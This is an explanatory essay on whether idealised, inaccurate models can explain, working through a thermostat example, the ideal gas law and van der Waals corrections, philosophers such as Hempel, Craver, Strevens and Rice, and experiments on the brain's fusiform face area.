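# Can an inaccurate model explain? Idealisation and approximate fit in neuroscience and AI interpretability

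## Why inaccuracy seems to rule out explanation

Scientists often explain a complicated system by building a simpler model of it. Neuroscientists do this with brains, and machine-learning researchers do it with artificial neural networks, the webs of simple computing units behind current AI systems. In one well-known neuroscience model, a patch on the underside of the human brain called the fusiform face area follows a sorting rule, responding when a picture shows a face and not otherwise. The actual patch sometimes gets the sorting wrong. Richmond argues in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?* that the sorting rule is a good model of the brain only if the brain's causal structure mirrors the rule, and neuroscientists know that it does not, at least not perfectly. It is therefore unclear how the model can explain anything.

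### The terms, in one house

A house has a thermostat in the hall. Throughout a winter's day the hall warms and cools, but it never gets much colder than 19 degrees. The explanation is that when the hall drops to 19, the thermostat closes a switch, which starts the boiler. The boiler heats the radiators, and they warm the hall until it reaches 21, when the thermostat opens the switch again.

That answer is a model, a simplified description of a real system. That system is the model's *target*, here the heating in this house. The *explanandum* is the fact or pattern that someone wants explained, here that the hall stays between about 19 and 21 degrees. The size of the gas bill would be a different explanandum, and a model that explains the temperature well may explain the bill poorly.

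The model omits the make of the boiler and the route of the pipes. This is *abstraction*, which means leaving out detail without saying anything false. The model also assumes that the radiators heat up instantly when the boiler starts and cool instantly when it stops. This is an *idealisation*, an assumption that the modeller knows to be false of the target but keeps on purpose, here to avoid working out how long iron holds its heat.

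Real radiators stay warm for a while, so the real hall reaches 21.4 degrees where the model has 21. An *approximation* is a description close to the truth by some stated measure, so 21 counts as one if the standard is "within half a degree" but not if it is "within a tenth". Idealisations can be very poor approximations. In *Challenging Kirchhoff on the Semantics of Models and Theories*, Drayson mentions infinite populations among the usual examples of idealisation, and no real population is anywhere near infinite.

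*Structural correspondence* is a mapping under which dependencies among the model's parts match causal dependencies among the target's parts. In the model, the boiler depends on the switch and the switch on the thermostat, and the wiring creates the same dependencies in the house. Turning up the dial makes both the modelled hall and the real one settle at a higher temperature, and cutting the wire to the boiler makes both go cold. The correspondence is approximate if it fails in some cases. For example, if someone props the front door open, a draught may chill the thermostat while the hall is still warm. The boiler then starts in the house but stays off in the model.

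Two influential standards for explanation seem to require us to conclude that the thermostat has nothing to do with why the house stays warm, or that the model fails to explain it. Few people would draw either conclusion.

### The demand for truth

In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) treated an explanation as an argument. Their first example is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water, in which the mercury drops briefly and then rises fast. The premises include particular facts (the thermometer is a glass tube containing mercury, and it is in hot water) and general laws (glass and mercury expand when heated, mercury much more than glass, and glass conducts heat slowly). These premises imply that the mercury will first drop, because the glass expands before the heat reaches the mercury, and then rise. Hempel and Oppenheim called the premises the explanans.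 They used "explanandum" for the sentence that describes the phenomenon, but this report uses it for the phenomenon itself.

"Studies in the Logic of Explanation" sets four conditions on a sound explanation. The explanandum (what is explained) must follow logically from the explanans (what explains it). The explanans must contain general laws that the derivation needs. It must also be testable by experiment or observation, and its sentences must be true.

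The last condition looks strict, and Hempel and Oppenheim considered a weaker one, which required only that the available evidence strongly support the explanans. They rejected it because an account could then be a correct explanation while the evidence favoured it and stop being one when later findings counted heavily against it. People say instead that such an account was never correct, although there was once good reason to believe it.

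Idealisations do badly under either version. A discarded theory was at least plausible in its day, but nobody ever had evidence for the idealisation that radiators heat up instantly.

The face model also fails Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions, in a slightly different way. Its law can be written as "the area responds to a picture if and only if the picture shows a face", which a single response to an electrical socket would make false. A looser law, for instance that the area responds to most faces and to few other things, is true, but it makes it only likely that the area will respond to the face now on the screen. The conditions require that the response follow deductively, so the looser law fails too. Hempel and Oppenheim knew about statistical laws but restricted their essay to laws without exceptions.

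A condition on sentences still matters for explanations that use models, even though a model is not a sentence. Anyone who explains something with a model has to claim that the model stands in some relation to its target, and that claim is true or false. Drayson distinguishes models, which misrepresent by being inaccurate, from theories, which misrepresent by being false, and holds that a theory can be true even if most of its models misrepresent. But the claim relating a model to its target still has to be true, so we need to say what that relation must be.

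### Same answers, different steps

Matching the target's behaviour is not enough. The entry on mechanistic explanation in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the standard counterexample: a falling barometer allows people to predict a storm and does nothing to explain it. Craver, in *When mechanistic models explain*, adds cases from the history of science, among them Balmer's formula for the light that hydrogen gives off:

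λ = 3645.6 × n² / (n² − 4)

For n = 3, Balmer's formula gives about 6562, the wavelength of hydrogen's red line in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre). The formula is very accurate, but it does nothing to explain why the line is there.

Craver also points out that a slide rule, which is two sticks with logarithmic scales on them, simulates human skill at multiplication, although most people do not multiply that way. Two computer programs can illustrate the same point. One multiplies 6 by 7 by adding 6 seven times, passing through 6, 12, 18 and so on up to 42. The other looks up the logarithms of 6 and 7, which are about 0.778 and 0.845, adds them to get 1.623, then converts back and rounds to get 42. Someone who saw only the questions and answers could not tell the programs apart.

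Someone who could change the programs' internal states could tell them apart. Adding 1 to the adding program's running total halfway through makes it return 43, while adding 1 to the sum in the logarithm program makes it return 420. Corrupting the table entry for 7 makes the logarithm program give wrong answers for every product that involves a 7, but doesn't affect the adding program, which has no table. Although each program models the other's answers perfectly, it is a bad model of how the other computes them.

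A model can also come close to matching a system's internal process without matching all of its outputs. Suppose a third program multiplies by repeated addition but skips one of the additions in one run out of a hundred, so that it occasionally returns 36 for 6 times 7. The two reliable programs predict its answers equally well, 99 times in 100. Counting right and wrong answers therefore can't show that only the adding program comes close to describing how the third program works.

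The two achievements are not fully independent, because a model that matched every internal dependency of its target, exceptions included, would also match every output. A wrong output therefore proves that the internal match is imperfect, but it doesn't show how imperfect. For the face area, Richmond sketches what he calls a cartoon version of the full model, in which the brain works out edges from the incoming light, shapes from edges, objects from shapes, and then whether the object is a face. An error at the end of that sequence could mean that the model is wrong about one step in rare conditions, or about the whole sequence.

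Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, calls a model "global" if it consists of a single principle that maps inputs to outputs. She reports that the "new mechanists", philosophers who hold that biologists explain by describing mechanisms, count these models as black boxes that explain nothing. Other models posit inner parts, but only as a guess. *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation* (2020) describes early computer simulations of vision in which symbols are compared and concatenated; a researcher could run such a simulation without believing that the visual system performs any of those operations. Craver calls such conjectures "how-possibly" models and contrasts them with "how-actually" models, which describe the parts and activities that really produce the phenomenon.

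Craver gives a practical reason to care about the difference even when the predictions are good. A model of the mechanism lets us answer more questions about what would happen if conditions changed, including when the usual pattern would break down. He illustrates this with Daniel Povinelli's experiments on chimpanzees that could use a stick to push a peanut out of a clear tube. When Povinelli used a tube with a trap in its floor, three of the seven chimpanzees learned to push from the end farther from the peanut. He then turned the tube over, so that the trap was overhead and harmless, and they kept pushing from the far end. Their rule had fitted every earlier case but included nothing about what the trap did.

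### The demand for a matching mechanism

Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, made this contrast into a requirement. A mathematical model explains a neural phenomenon, rather than just redescribing it, only if elements of the model map plausibly onto elements of the mechanism behind the phenomenon. *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (Cao and Yamins, 2021) reproduces the full statement, which has two clauses. Each variable in the model must stand for an identifiable part, activity or organisational feature of the mechanism. Where one variable depends on another in the model, the corresponding parts of the mechanism must be causally related.

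Let x be the low-level visual features of a picture, such as its edges and contrasts. Let f(x) be 1 if the picture shows a face and 0 if it does not, and let g(x) be 1 if the face area responds and 0 if it does not. According to the face model, g(x) = f(x) for every x. The clause about variables poses little difficulty, since activity early in the visual system carries x and the face area produces a response. The dependency is the problem, because the face area responds to some pictures without faces (f(x) = 0, g(x) = 1) and does not respond to some pictures with faces (f(x) = 1, g(x) = 0).

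The requirement seems less strict than it first looks, judging by what its defenders write elsewhere. Craver remarks that few models match even the outward phenomenon exactly, because they leave out detail, are usually only approximate, and simplify to fit some piece of mathematics. He asks for a description that is "true (or true enough)", and adds that an ideally complete description of a mechanism would be too unwieldy to enlighten anyone. Ross, in *Dynamical Models and Explanation*, attributes to Kaplan and Craver the further claim that a model explains better the more relevant detail it includes, which implies that explanation comes in degrees. These remarks leave open how inaccurate a model can be and still explain.

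### The argument and the replies to it

Put together, the two demands yield a short argument:

1. A model explains a behaviour of its target only if it mirrors the causal structure that produces the behaviour.
2. This model does not mirror that causal structure.
3. Therefore this model does not explain the behaviour.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Whether the premises are true depends largely on what "mirrors" means. If it means matching in every case, the face model plainly fails to mirror the brain, but it is doubtful that explanation requires this. If it means matching well enough, the requirement is easy to accept, but we need a standard for "enough" to tell whether the face model meets it.

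One reply is to weaken the demand for mirroring and supply such a standard. Cao and Yamins do this for models of the visual system. They ask that a model be "runnable", meaning that it captures enough of the causal structure to reproduce the phenomenon, and that researchers map it onto a brain by the same methods they use to map one animal's brain onto another's. Their treatment of the single neuron shows the attitude. The usual formula takes the firing rates of the neurons that feed into neuron i, multiplies each by a weight, adds them up with a constant, and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function N, such as a threshold:

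nᵢ(x) = N[ Σⱼ aⱼᵢ nⱼ(x) + b ]

Cao and Yamins say that this is not a completely accurate description of real neurons. They keep it as a provisional abstraction, arguing that a model built from such units can still explain a capacity if the inaccuracies are small or irrelevant to that capacity. Ross goes further and disputes that every explanatory model in neuroscience has to map onto a mechanism. But if this requirement is weakened too far, the slide rule would count as an explanation of how children multiply.

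Richmond's own answer is to keep the demand for accuracy but narrow what the model is supposed to explain. On his view, neuroscientists want to understand the striking success of face recognition, and have no interest in a model that also captures every slip due to boredom, tiredness or too much coffee. To call a response a misrepresentation is to say that it departs from the causal structure under study, and modellers can often ignore such departures with little loss. But some errors, such as seeing faces in electrical sockets, are systematic and so carry information about the mechanism. A good model may need to include them.

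The worry about narrowing is that any model can account for its own successes once someone sets its failures aside, so Ptolemy's astronomy could pass as an explanation. Richmond replies that scientists have ordinary grounds for preferring one way of choosing what a model should explain to another. They can consider how well the choice fits with the rest of the animal's behaviour and with models of other tasks, and how much idealisation it needs for what it delivers. These grounds are sensible, but they require case-by-case judgement and do not amount to a test.

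Some scientists have accepted the conclusion. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the electrical pulse in the giant nerve fibre of the squid, which can be used to derive many electrical features of many kinds of neuron. According to Craver, they insisted that the equations did not explain the pulse, and the explanation came later, as other researchers worked out the mechanism. A model that does not explain can still predict, summarise data and suggest experiments. But if explanation requires a perfect match, and Craver is right about how rarely models match anything exactly, neuroscience would have almost no explanations, and the thermostat example would not count as one either.

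The remaining reply is that the false part of the model contributes nothing to the explanation. This works well for the radiators. The hall would still stay warm, and for the same reason, if the instant radiators were replaced with slow ones, so the explanation doesn't depend on the false assumption. Philosophers have developed this idea most fully for the ideal gas law. It is harder to apply to the face area, where the inaccuracy is in the dependency that is supposed to provide the explanation.

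Michael Kirchhoff's book *The Idealized Mind* (2025) offers a more radical version. As Drayson reports it, Kirchhoff holds that idealisations do not represent their targets at all, so they cannot misrepresent them, and that talk based on idealisations is neither true nor false. Drayson doubts that this is coherent, because a modeller who uses an idealised model to work out what one cause contributes in a real system needs the model to represent that system in some way. Otherwise the reasoning would not be about that system. She points to a less drastic view, that an idealised model can represent its target accurately as long as nobody assumes that the two must share their features.

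## How philosophers defend the false assumptions behind the ideal gas law

Squeezing a gas into half its volume at a constant temperature roughly doubles its pressure. Physicists explain this regularity, Boyle's law, with a model whose molecules have no size and exert no forces on one another. No real gas has molecules like that, but *Explanatory Schemas and the Process of Model Building* puts the burden of proof on anyone who denies that such models explain, because so many people regard them as exemplary explanations. Philosophers disagree about why the false assumptions don't undermine the explanation, and about whether they contribute to it.

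### Boyle's law, step by step

Suppose one molecule of mass m flies back and forth at speed v between the left and right walls of a cubic box with sides of length L.

1. When the molecule bounces off the right wall, its momentum changes from mv to −mv, so it gives the wall a push of 2mv.
2. It returns to that wall after travelling a distance of 2L, which takes a time of 2L/v.
3. Its average force on the wall is therefore 2mv ÷ (2L/v) = mv²/L.
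4. Pressure is force divided by area, and the wall's area is L², so the pressure is mv²/L³, or mv²/V, where V is the volume of the box.
5. A gas has a huge number N of molecules moving in all three directions. If ⟨v²⟩ is the average of their squared speeds, a third of it belongs to each direction, and the total pressure is P = Nm⟨v²⟩/3V.
6. The temperature fixes the molecules' average energy of motion, and with it ⟨v²⟩. At a constant temperature, P × V therefore stays the same.

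Halving the volume doubles the pressure because molecules hit each part of the wall twice as often. Writing their energy of motion in terms of the temperature T turns the result into the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, where n is the amount of gas in moles and R is a constant.

This derivation makes three false assumptions. The first is that molecules are points, so each can move through the whole box. The second is that they exert no forces at a distance, so no attraction slows a molecule as it nears the wall. The third is that they never collide with each other, which, as Strevens (2011) notes in *Depth*, follows from their being points. In real carbon dioxide at room temperature and pressure, a molecule collides billions of times a second and travels less than a ten-thousandth of a millimetre between collisions.

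The collisions matter so little because two identical molecules that meet head-on swap velocities. One of them then carries to the wall the momentum that the other would have delivered.

### One gas in two containers

How much the other assumptions matter depends on how crowded the molecules are. The van der Waals equation corrects for both size and attraction. For one mole of gas it is:

P = RT/(V − b) − a/V²

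The constant b is the volume the molecules exclude one another from, and a measures how strongly they attract each other. Attraction lowers the pressure because the rest of the gas pulls back on a molecule about to hit the wall. For carbon dioxide, b is about 0.0427 litres per mole and a is about 3.59 litres² atmospheres per mole². Setting both to zero gives the ideal gas law.

| One mole of carbon dioxide at 300 K | In 24.6 litres | In 0.5 litres |
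|---|---|---|
| Ideal gas law | 1.0007 atm | 49.2 atm |
| Correction for size | +0.0017 atm | +4.6 atm |
| Correction for attraction | −0.0059 atm | −14.4 atm |
| Van der Waals equation | 0.9965 atm | 39.5 atm |
| Error of the ideal law | about 0.4% too high | about 25% too high |

The van der Waals equation is also an approximation, with two constants fitted to each gas, but it is much more accurate than the ideal law in the small container, so it is good enough to use as a standard of comparison.

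In the large container, the model explains what people usually want explained. The van der Waals equation predicts that halving the volume from 49.2 litres to 24.6 multiplies the pressure by 1.996. The model shows why the pressure roughly doubles, but not why it rises by slightly less than that. Crooked Timber's *Idealisations in Economics* notes that something can be relevant to a quantity's exact value but irrelevant to its having roughly that value.

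The model explains less in the small container. Halving the volume from 1 litre to 0.5 multiplies the pressure by only 1.78. The model still shows why squeezing the gas raises its pressure steeply, but it can't show why the pressure is 39.5 atmospheres rather than 49, because most of that difference comes from attraction between molecules. If the gas is squeezed further at 300 K, it starts to turn into liquid at about 66 atmospheres, and the pressure then stays constant while the volume shrinks. The model can't explain this, because molecules that do not attract one another would never form a liquid.

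Even in the large container, the model cannot explain some of a gas's properties. Warming a mole of point particles by one degree at constant volume takes about 12.5 joules, but warming a mole of carbon dioxide takes about 29, because its molecules also rotate and vibrate, which point particles cannot do.

One way to handle these limits is to attach provisos to the law. SHiPS's *Teaching Science Lawlessly* suggests "for all temperatures well above zero" and "for all pressures not too high", and notes that the formula does not show its dependence on temperature at all. With these provisos, a student knows when to trust the law, but not why its false assumptions are harmless when it holds.

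### False assumptions as signals

For Strevens, to explain a phenomenon is to say how it was caused, using only the difference-makers, the factors whose change would have changed the phenomenon. To find them, one takes an accurate causal story and removes details as long as what remains still guarantees the phenomenon or makes it very likely. The removed details affect how the phenomenon happens but not whether it happens. Strevens calls this the kairetic account, after a Greek word for a decisive point.

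Suppose we want to explain why halving the volume of the gas in the large container roughly doubles its pressure. The accurate account includes the exact size of the molecules and the exact strength of their attraction. We can still derive the rough doubling if we replace both with the vaguer claim that their effects are tiny at this volume, so the exact values make no difference to the rough doubling.

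Abstraction alone does not explain why anyone would say something false. Strevens, in *The Structure of Asymptotic Idealization*, describes the further step as taking an accurate model and setting one of its parameters to a value it does not really have, often zero. This makes the calculation easier. On his view, denying outright that molecules attract one another also forcefully conveys that attraction plays no part in the explanation. This denial works as a signal only for people who already know that molecules attract one another, and it would misinform anyone else.

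Strevens therefore stays close to Hempel and Oppenheim's demand for truth. Rice (2019), in *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, quotes him as saying that no causal account of explanation "allows non-veridical models to explain". On his view, an idealised model has two parts. One explains by correctly describing the difference-makers, and the other is false and indicates what makes no difference.

Whether the signal is correct depends on what is being explained. When someone squeezes the gas in the small container from 1 litre to 0.5, the pressure rises with or without attraction, but attraction makes a large difference to whether it ends up near 39.5 atmospheres. Setting attraction to zero is therefore harmless when explaining the rise but misleading when explaining the final value.

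An accurate prediction does not show that the signal is correct. For the half-litre of carbon dioxide at about 1,025 K, the ideal law gives 168 atmospheres and the van der Waals equation gives 170. The values are close because the law's two false assumptions cause errors of about 9% in opposite directions, which nearly cancel. Correcting for molecular size alone would raise the prediction to 184 atmospheres, and correcting for attraction alone would lower it to 154. Rice quotes a test from Mehmet Elgin and Elliott Sober, who call idealisations harmless if correcting them would make little difference to the predicted value. The hot gas passes this test if the assumptions are corrected together and fails it if they are corrected one at a time. On Strevens's account it should fail, because each factor makes a difference given the other.

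### Patterns, samples and families of gases

Angela Potochnik, whose book *Idealization and the Aims of Science* Richmond draws on for the face area, is more permissive. She thinks models reveal causal patterns, which are regular dependencies that can have exceptions. As Rice reports her view, a model can neglect a cause that makes a difference if that cause is relatively unimportant to the pattern researchers are studying. Carbon dioxide in the small container still fits the pattern "less room, more hits, higher pressure", although attraction weakens the effect. A physicist studying how crowding affects pressure could treat attraction as a complication, but an engineer deciding how thick to make a gas cylinder could not.

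This permission has a limit. Rice cites Potochnik's requirement that an explanation of an event account for every cause that significantly influences the event's probability. Attraction lowers the pressure in the small container by 14 atmospheres, so it is hard to see how an explanation of that pressure could leave it out. Cases in between are more difficult, because researchers could reasonably disagree about what is significant.

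Catherine Elgin's *True Enough* defends what she calls felicitous falsehoods through the idea of exemplification. A paint card exemplifies a shade of green because it has that shade and the shop uses it to draw attention to the shade. The card is no use as a sample of the wall's size or texture, but nobody takes it for one. In the same way, the ideal gas exemplifies how pressure depends on volume, without other factors obscuring the relationship. In *Idealizations and Understanding*, Sullivan and Khalifa (2019) take Elgin to suggest that such falsehoods are valuable in themselves and not only as a means to understanding, though they add that this reading is debatable.

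This defence works only if the real gas has the feature that the model exemplifies. In the large container, pressure is inversely proportional to volume to within half a percent. In the small one, the gas and the model share only the weaker feature that pressure rises as volume falls, so someone who inferred the exact proportion from the model would be wrong about the gas.

Robert Batterman and Collin Rice (2014) instead ask why such different systems behave alike. The University of Texas at Austin's *Scientific Models* illustrates the question with gases: why should xenon behave like nitrogen, or acetone vapour like ammonia? Batterman and Rice borrow from physics the idea of a *universality class*, a group of systems whose differences in detail are irrelevant to the large-scale behaviour they share. On their account, scientists are entitled to explain with an imaginary system, such as a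 gas of points, because it belongs to the same class as real gases. Its parts need not resemble theirs.

Rice mentions that fluids and magnets behave alike near their critical points, and that very different species all end up with equal numbers of males and females. Physicists explain the similarity between fluids and magnets by repeatedly replacing the description of each system with a coarser one that has fewer variables, and showing that different starting descriptions lead to the same result.

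Gases need nothing so elaborate. The virial equation, which Sullivan and Khalifa use for a purpose of their own, corrects the ideal law with a series of terms:

PV/NkT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + D/V³ + …

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, and Nk equals nR. B reflects interactions between pairs of molecules, C between triplets, and so on. At a given temperature, carbon dioxide's pressure differs from nitrogen's only because these coefficients differ. As V grows, every term after the 1 shrinks towards zero, whatever its coefficient, so all gases approach the same law. When the molecules are crowded together, the gases behave differently. By the van der Waals equation, a mole of nitrogen in half a litre at 300 K has a pressure of about 48 atmospheres, which is much closer to the ideal gas's pressure than to carbon dioxide's.

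### Whether the falsehoods add anything

Sullivan and Khalifa accept that idealised models help scientists understand gases, but they deny that the false parts deserve any credit beyond being convenient. Their argument has three steps, and they apply each one to the gas.

First, they argue that an idealisation only makes calculations easier or certain features more noticeable. Their derivation of the gas law shows how much work the false assumption saves. It begins with the partition function Z, a weighted count of the states that are open to the gas. If the molecules ignore one another, each has room in proportion to V wherever the others are, so N of them together contribute V multiplied by itself N times:

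Z = V^N f(T)^N

P = kT × d(ln Z)/dV = NkT/V

The function f depends only on the temperature and drops out. The false assumption permits the multiplication, because a molecule that took up space or attracted others would affect where those others were likely to be.

Second, they show that a more accurate derivation gives the same understanding. Without the assumption that molecules don't interact, statistical mechanics gives the virial equation instead. The van der Waals constants put B for carbon dioxide at about −0.10 litres per mole at 300 K, so the pair term B/V is about −0.004 in the large container and −0.21 in the small one. Someone who used the virial equation would learn that interactions barely matter in the large container, as the ideal model suggests, but matter a great deal in the small one.

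Third, they argue that the idealisation is informative only where it approximates the more accurate account. If the interaction terms had not become negligible in the accurate derivation, setting them to zero would have wrongly implied that they were irrelevant.

A defender of Strevens might reply that without the simpler model, scientists could have missed that interactions are irrelevant. Sullivan and Khalifa answer with a deliberately silly case, in which people can grasp that Einstein's IQ has no bearing on gases only by supposing that gas particles are a community of sentient beings who have banished Einstein. The supposition leads them to a truth, but it seems wrong to credit it with epistemic value (value as a means to knowledge or understanding). Sullivan and Khalifa propose instead that accepting a claim has epistemic value if the claim is approximately true and has valuable consequences.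 Their case shows that leading someone to a truth is not enough. But if approximate truth is required, idealisations that fall short of it have no epistemic value by definition, and a defender of useful falsehoods has no reason to accept that definition.

Another objection is that people with limited minds cannot follow the accurate derivation, so only the idealised one gives them understanding. Sullivan and Khalifa distinguish understanding a model's content, which they call legibility, from understanding the phenomenon. Even a crackpot model can be perfectly legible. They accept that a model must be legible to give a scientist understanding, but they see no argument that legibility is itself an epistemic good. They conclude only that the existing examples fail to show that falsehoods have this kind of value, not that falsehoods could never have it.

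The ideal gas law is an easy case because physicists can check it against a more accurate theory, the virial equation. Where no such theory is available, a model has to be checked against data. Sullivan and Khalifa discuss Thomas Schelling's model of segregated cities, in which two types of agent live on a grid and each moves to the nearest free space unless at least 30% of its neighbours are of its own type. The grid ends up segregated. The model omits moving costs and racist housing laws, both of which matter in real cities. Later researchers replaced the uniform 30% with preferences taken from surveys and still found that such preferences contribute to segregation. If they had found that racist institutions or individual prejudice accounted for all of it, there would be no reason to think that Schelling had identified a real cause, even though his model produces segregation.

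### Whether the true part comes apart from the false part

Rice objects to a strategy that he finds in Strevens, the mechanists and many others. It requires three assumptions: that the target's causes divide into relevant and irrelevant ones, that the model divides into accurate and inaccurate parts, and that the inaccurate parts distort only irrelevant causes. Rice disputes only the second and third.

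Rice challenges the second assumption by asking what the ideal gas law would look like without its idealisations. He lists six, including that the molecules obey Newtonian mechanics and that their velocities are statistically independent. Independence lets physicists derive the distribution of the molecules' speeds from the central limit theorem, by which the sum of many independent random quantities follows a bell curve. He argues that this mathematics doesn't apply without the idealisations, so removing them leaves no accurate part of the model that could provide the explanation. He concludes that such models are "holistically distorted".

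This argument is weak in the case of the gas. The virial equation is a fair answer to Rice's question about molecular size and forces. Rice also says that forces between molecules make their speeds depart from the ideal distribution, but in classical statistical mechanics those forces affect the molecules' positions and not their distribution of speeds at a given temperature. The derivation can therefore correct its treatment of positions without changing its treatment of speeds. Rice could correctly reply that the virial equation keeps other idealisations, but Strevens needs only reason to think that each one is harmless for the explanandum.

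Boiling and other changes of phase are a better case for Rice. Physicists represent the change as a sharp break in the functions that describe the fluid. Those functions are smooth for any finite number of particles, so physicists let the number go to infinity. A more accurate model, with finitely many particles, would not have the break. Strevens reports John Norton's reply that no infinite system is involved and that the limit only helps to approximate the behaviour of a large finite one. Strevens thinks some cases need more than setting a parameter to zero. His example is genetic drift, the chance variation in how common a gene is from one generation to the next. A model of a finite population has no parameter that can be set to zero to remove drift. Population geneticists instead let the population grow without limit, which narrows the range of likely outcomes until only the expected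 one remains.

Rice disputes the third assumption, arguing that idealisations often distort things that do make a difference. In genetics, the Hardy–Weinberg model describes a gene with two variants, in proportions p and q. It predicts that a share p² of individuals have two copies of the first variant, 2pq have one of each, and q² have two copies of the second. If p is 0.6, those shares are 36%, 48% and 16%. The model assumes an infinite population with random mating and no selection, mutation or migration. Rice points out that the factors these assumptions exclude affect the evolution of most real populations, and that one of them, drift, affects all populations.

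For his objection to Strevens to succeed, Rice needs cases in which the distorted factor makes a difference to the very thing the model explains. In one of Strevens's examples, the gene for sickle-cell anaemia persists in places with malaria because one copy protects against malaria, although two copies cause severe illness. Drift affects exactly how common the gene is in any real population, but it doesn't help explain why the gene persists, so this example doesn't support Rice's objection.

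Rice proposes that an idealised model can explain by preserving the right dependencies, even if they hold for very different reasons in the model and in the target. The ideal gas law shows how pressure would change if the temperature changed, and membership of the same universality class ensures that the pressure of real gases changes in a similar way. But Rice's universality class consists of whatever systems show the dependencies of interest, so the slide rule again counts as an explanation of how children multiply. Requiring an account of why the differences between model and target do not matter might exclude the slide rule, but Rice says that scientists can use a model to explain without having such an account.

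Jones, in *Don't Blame the Idealizations*, treats the model's assumptions as limits on what it is about, which avoids dividing the model. The ideal gas law is then exactly true of gases made of point masses that do not interact. Kirchhoff, in *Author's Reply to Zoe Drayson*, similarly says that idealisations can serve as the "if" part of a conditional, from which scientists infer measurable consequences. If molecules had no size and exerted no forces, pressure would be inversely proportional to volume. This conditional is true, but we can use it to draw conclusions about carbon dioxide only if we add that carbon dioxide comes close enough to meeting the condition, which is true in one container but not the other.

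### What a model of a brain or a network would need

On Strevens's account, a model that leaves out misfires can explain why the face area responds to faces only if the causes of the misfires make no difference to that response. This gives a reason for Richmond's contrast between slips due to tiredness and systematic errors. Suppose two dark patches above a third make the area respond to a socket, and also help make it respond to faces. A model that leaves out the response to the socket then omits a cause that makes a difference to the response to faces. An overall accuracy score could not show whether a model has omitted such a cause, because errors inside a brain or network can cancel, as they do in the hot gas.

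Potochnik's view would allow more misfires, as long as the pattern is real and the model includes every significant influence on the response to be explained. For Elgin, the region or network must have the feature that the model exemplifies. If a model exemplifies a sequence of steps, as Richmond's cartoon version does, its target must go through those steps.

Batterman and Rice's approach suits a pattern that recurs across many brains, or across many networks trained from different random starting points. Researchers would have to find the same dependencies in those systems, and ideally show why the differences in wiring do not matter. Neuroscience has no counterpart to the virial equation that would express the differences between individual brains as separate terms that shrink under known conditions.

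Sullivan and Khalifa's argument implies that a simple model's credibility depends on something more accurate, either a better theory or good data. Neuroscientists have no complete model of a human brain to check a simple model against, so they have to rely on experiments. Researchers who study an artificial network can read every weight and rerun the network with any internal value changed, so they can measure how far a simple model departs from what the network does.

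## The fusiform face area and its responses to non-faces

In the simple model of the fusiform face area, pictures of faces cause activity in the region. Many neuroscientists add that this activity causes the experience of seeing a face. There is good evidence for both claims, but the region also *misfires*, meaning that it responds to some things that aren't faces. How much the misfires matter depends on what causes them and on what the model is supposed to explain.

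### How neuroscientists found the region

In *The Fusiform Face Area*, Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun (1997) scanned 15 people using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity indirectly through changes in blood oxygen. In 12 of them, a patch of the fusiform gyrus, a ridge on the underside of the brain, was significantly more active when the person looked at faces than at assorted common objects. The researchers located this patch separately in each person and then ran new tests on it.

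The new tests addressed other explanations of the result. The patch responded less to scrambled faces than to intact ones, so it was not reacting only to a face's light and dark areas. It also responded less to houses, so it was not reacting to just any familiar kind of thing, and less to hands, so it was not reacting to just any body part. Kanwisher and colleagues also asked people to match successive pictures, which forced them to attend to hands as well as faces, and faces still produced the stronger response. Tong (2000) concluded that the region is tuned to "the broad category of faces".

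These results are all differences in how strongly the region responds. None shows that it is inactive for other objects, so an all-or-nothing rule for its response is already a simplification.

### A search through 3.5 million pictures

A few experiments can cover only a tiny share of the pictures that might excite the region. In *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity*, Ratan Murty, Bashivan and colleagues (2021) therefore searched for counterexamples on a large scale. They counted the region as selective for faces if the pictures that excite it most are all faces, so a single non-face among them would count against the claim.

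Researchers scanned four people for about ten hours each, showing them each of 185 pictures at least 20 times. They then took an artificial network trained to recognise objects and fitted a weighted sum of its internal values to the average response of the fusiform face area. They did the same for regions that respond to bodies and to places. On pictures and people left out of the fitting, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.82 with the measured responses, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation was 0.77 for predictions by professors who study these regions, and 0.64 for lay people's ratings of how well each picture represented a face, body or place.

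Ratan Murty and colleagues used the fitted model to run an experiment too large for any scanner. They fed it about 3.5 million pictures and inspected the 5,000 with the highest predicted response in the face area. All of them were clearly faces. When they removed a database of only faces, the new top 5,000 still all contained faces. A second artificial network also produced faces when it generated new pictures to push the predicted response even higher.

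The method could have given a different answer. Ratan Murty and colleagues also applied it to units in another artificial network, chosen because they responded more to faces than to bodies, scenes and objects. For those units, 85% of the pictures that produced the strongest responses were not faces. A region can therefore pass the usual test for face selectivity and still respond most strongly to other things.

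The search has two limits. First, the responses to the 3.5 million pictures are predictions, and nobody scanned a person looking at the top-ranked pictures. The search would miss a non-face that excites the real region if the fitted model underrated it. Ratan Murty and colleagues expect their models to do badly on abstract pictures and on faces suggested only by context. Second, the search concerns only the strongest responses, and a region that responds most to faces may still respond moderately to an electrical socket.

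Some faces reliably produce more activity in the face area than others. The yes-or-no rule predicts the same response to every face, but the fitted model captures some of the differences. When Ratan Murty and colleagues compared pictures only within each region's preferred category, the model's predictions still had an average correlation of 0.50 with the measured responses, compared with 0.17 for the professors' predictions. By covering parts of each picture, they found that eyes and noses contribute most to the predicted response. In *The cortical canvas*, the images that best suit small volumes of the face areas are often blue, although human faces have warmer colours than their backgrounds. This raises the possibility that these areas are sensitive to people in their surroundings.

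### Stimulating the region with electricity

Schalk, Kapeller and colleagues (2017), in *Facephenes and rainbows*, tested whether activity in the region makes people see faces, which scans of people looking at pictures cannot show. Their patient already had strips of electrodes along his fusiform gyri for clinical reasons, and several neighbouring electrodes picked up strong responses to faces. When the researchers passed current through these sites, he saw an illusory face, whichever object he was looking at. They called it a "facephene". Stimulating nearby sites that responded more to colour made him see illusory rainbows. When he looked at a real face during stimulation of the face area, he said it changed "into an anime character", according to Discover's *Facephenes*.

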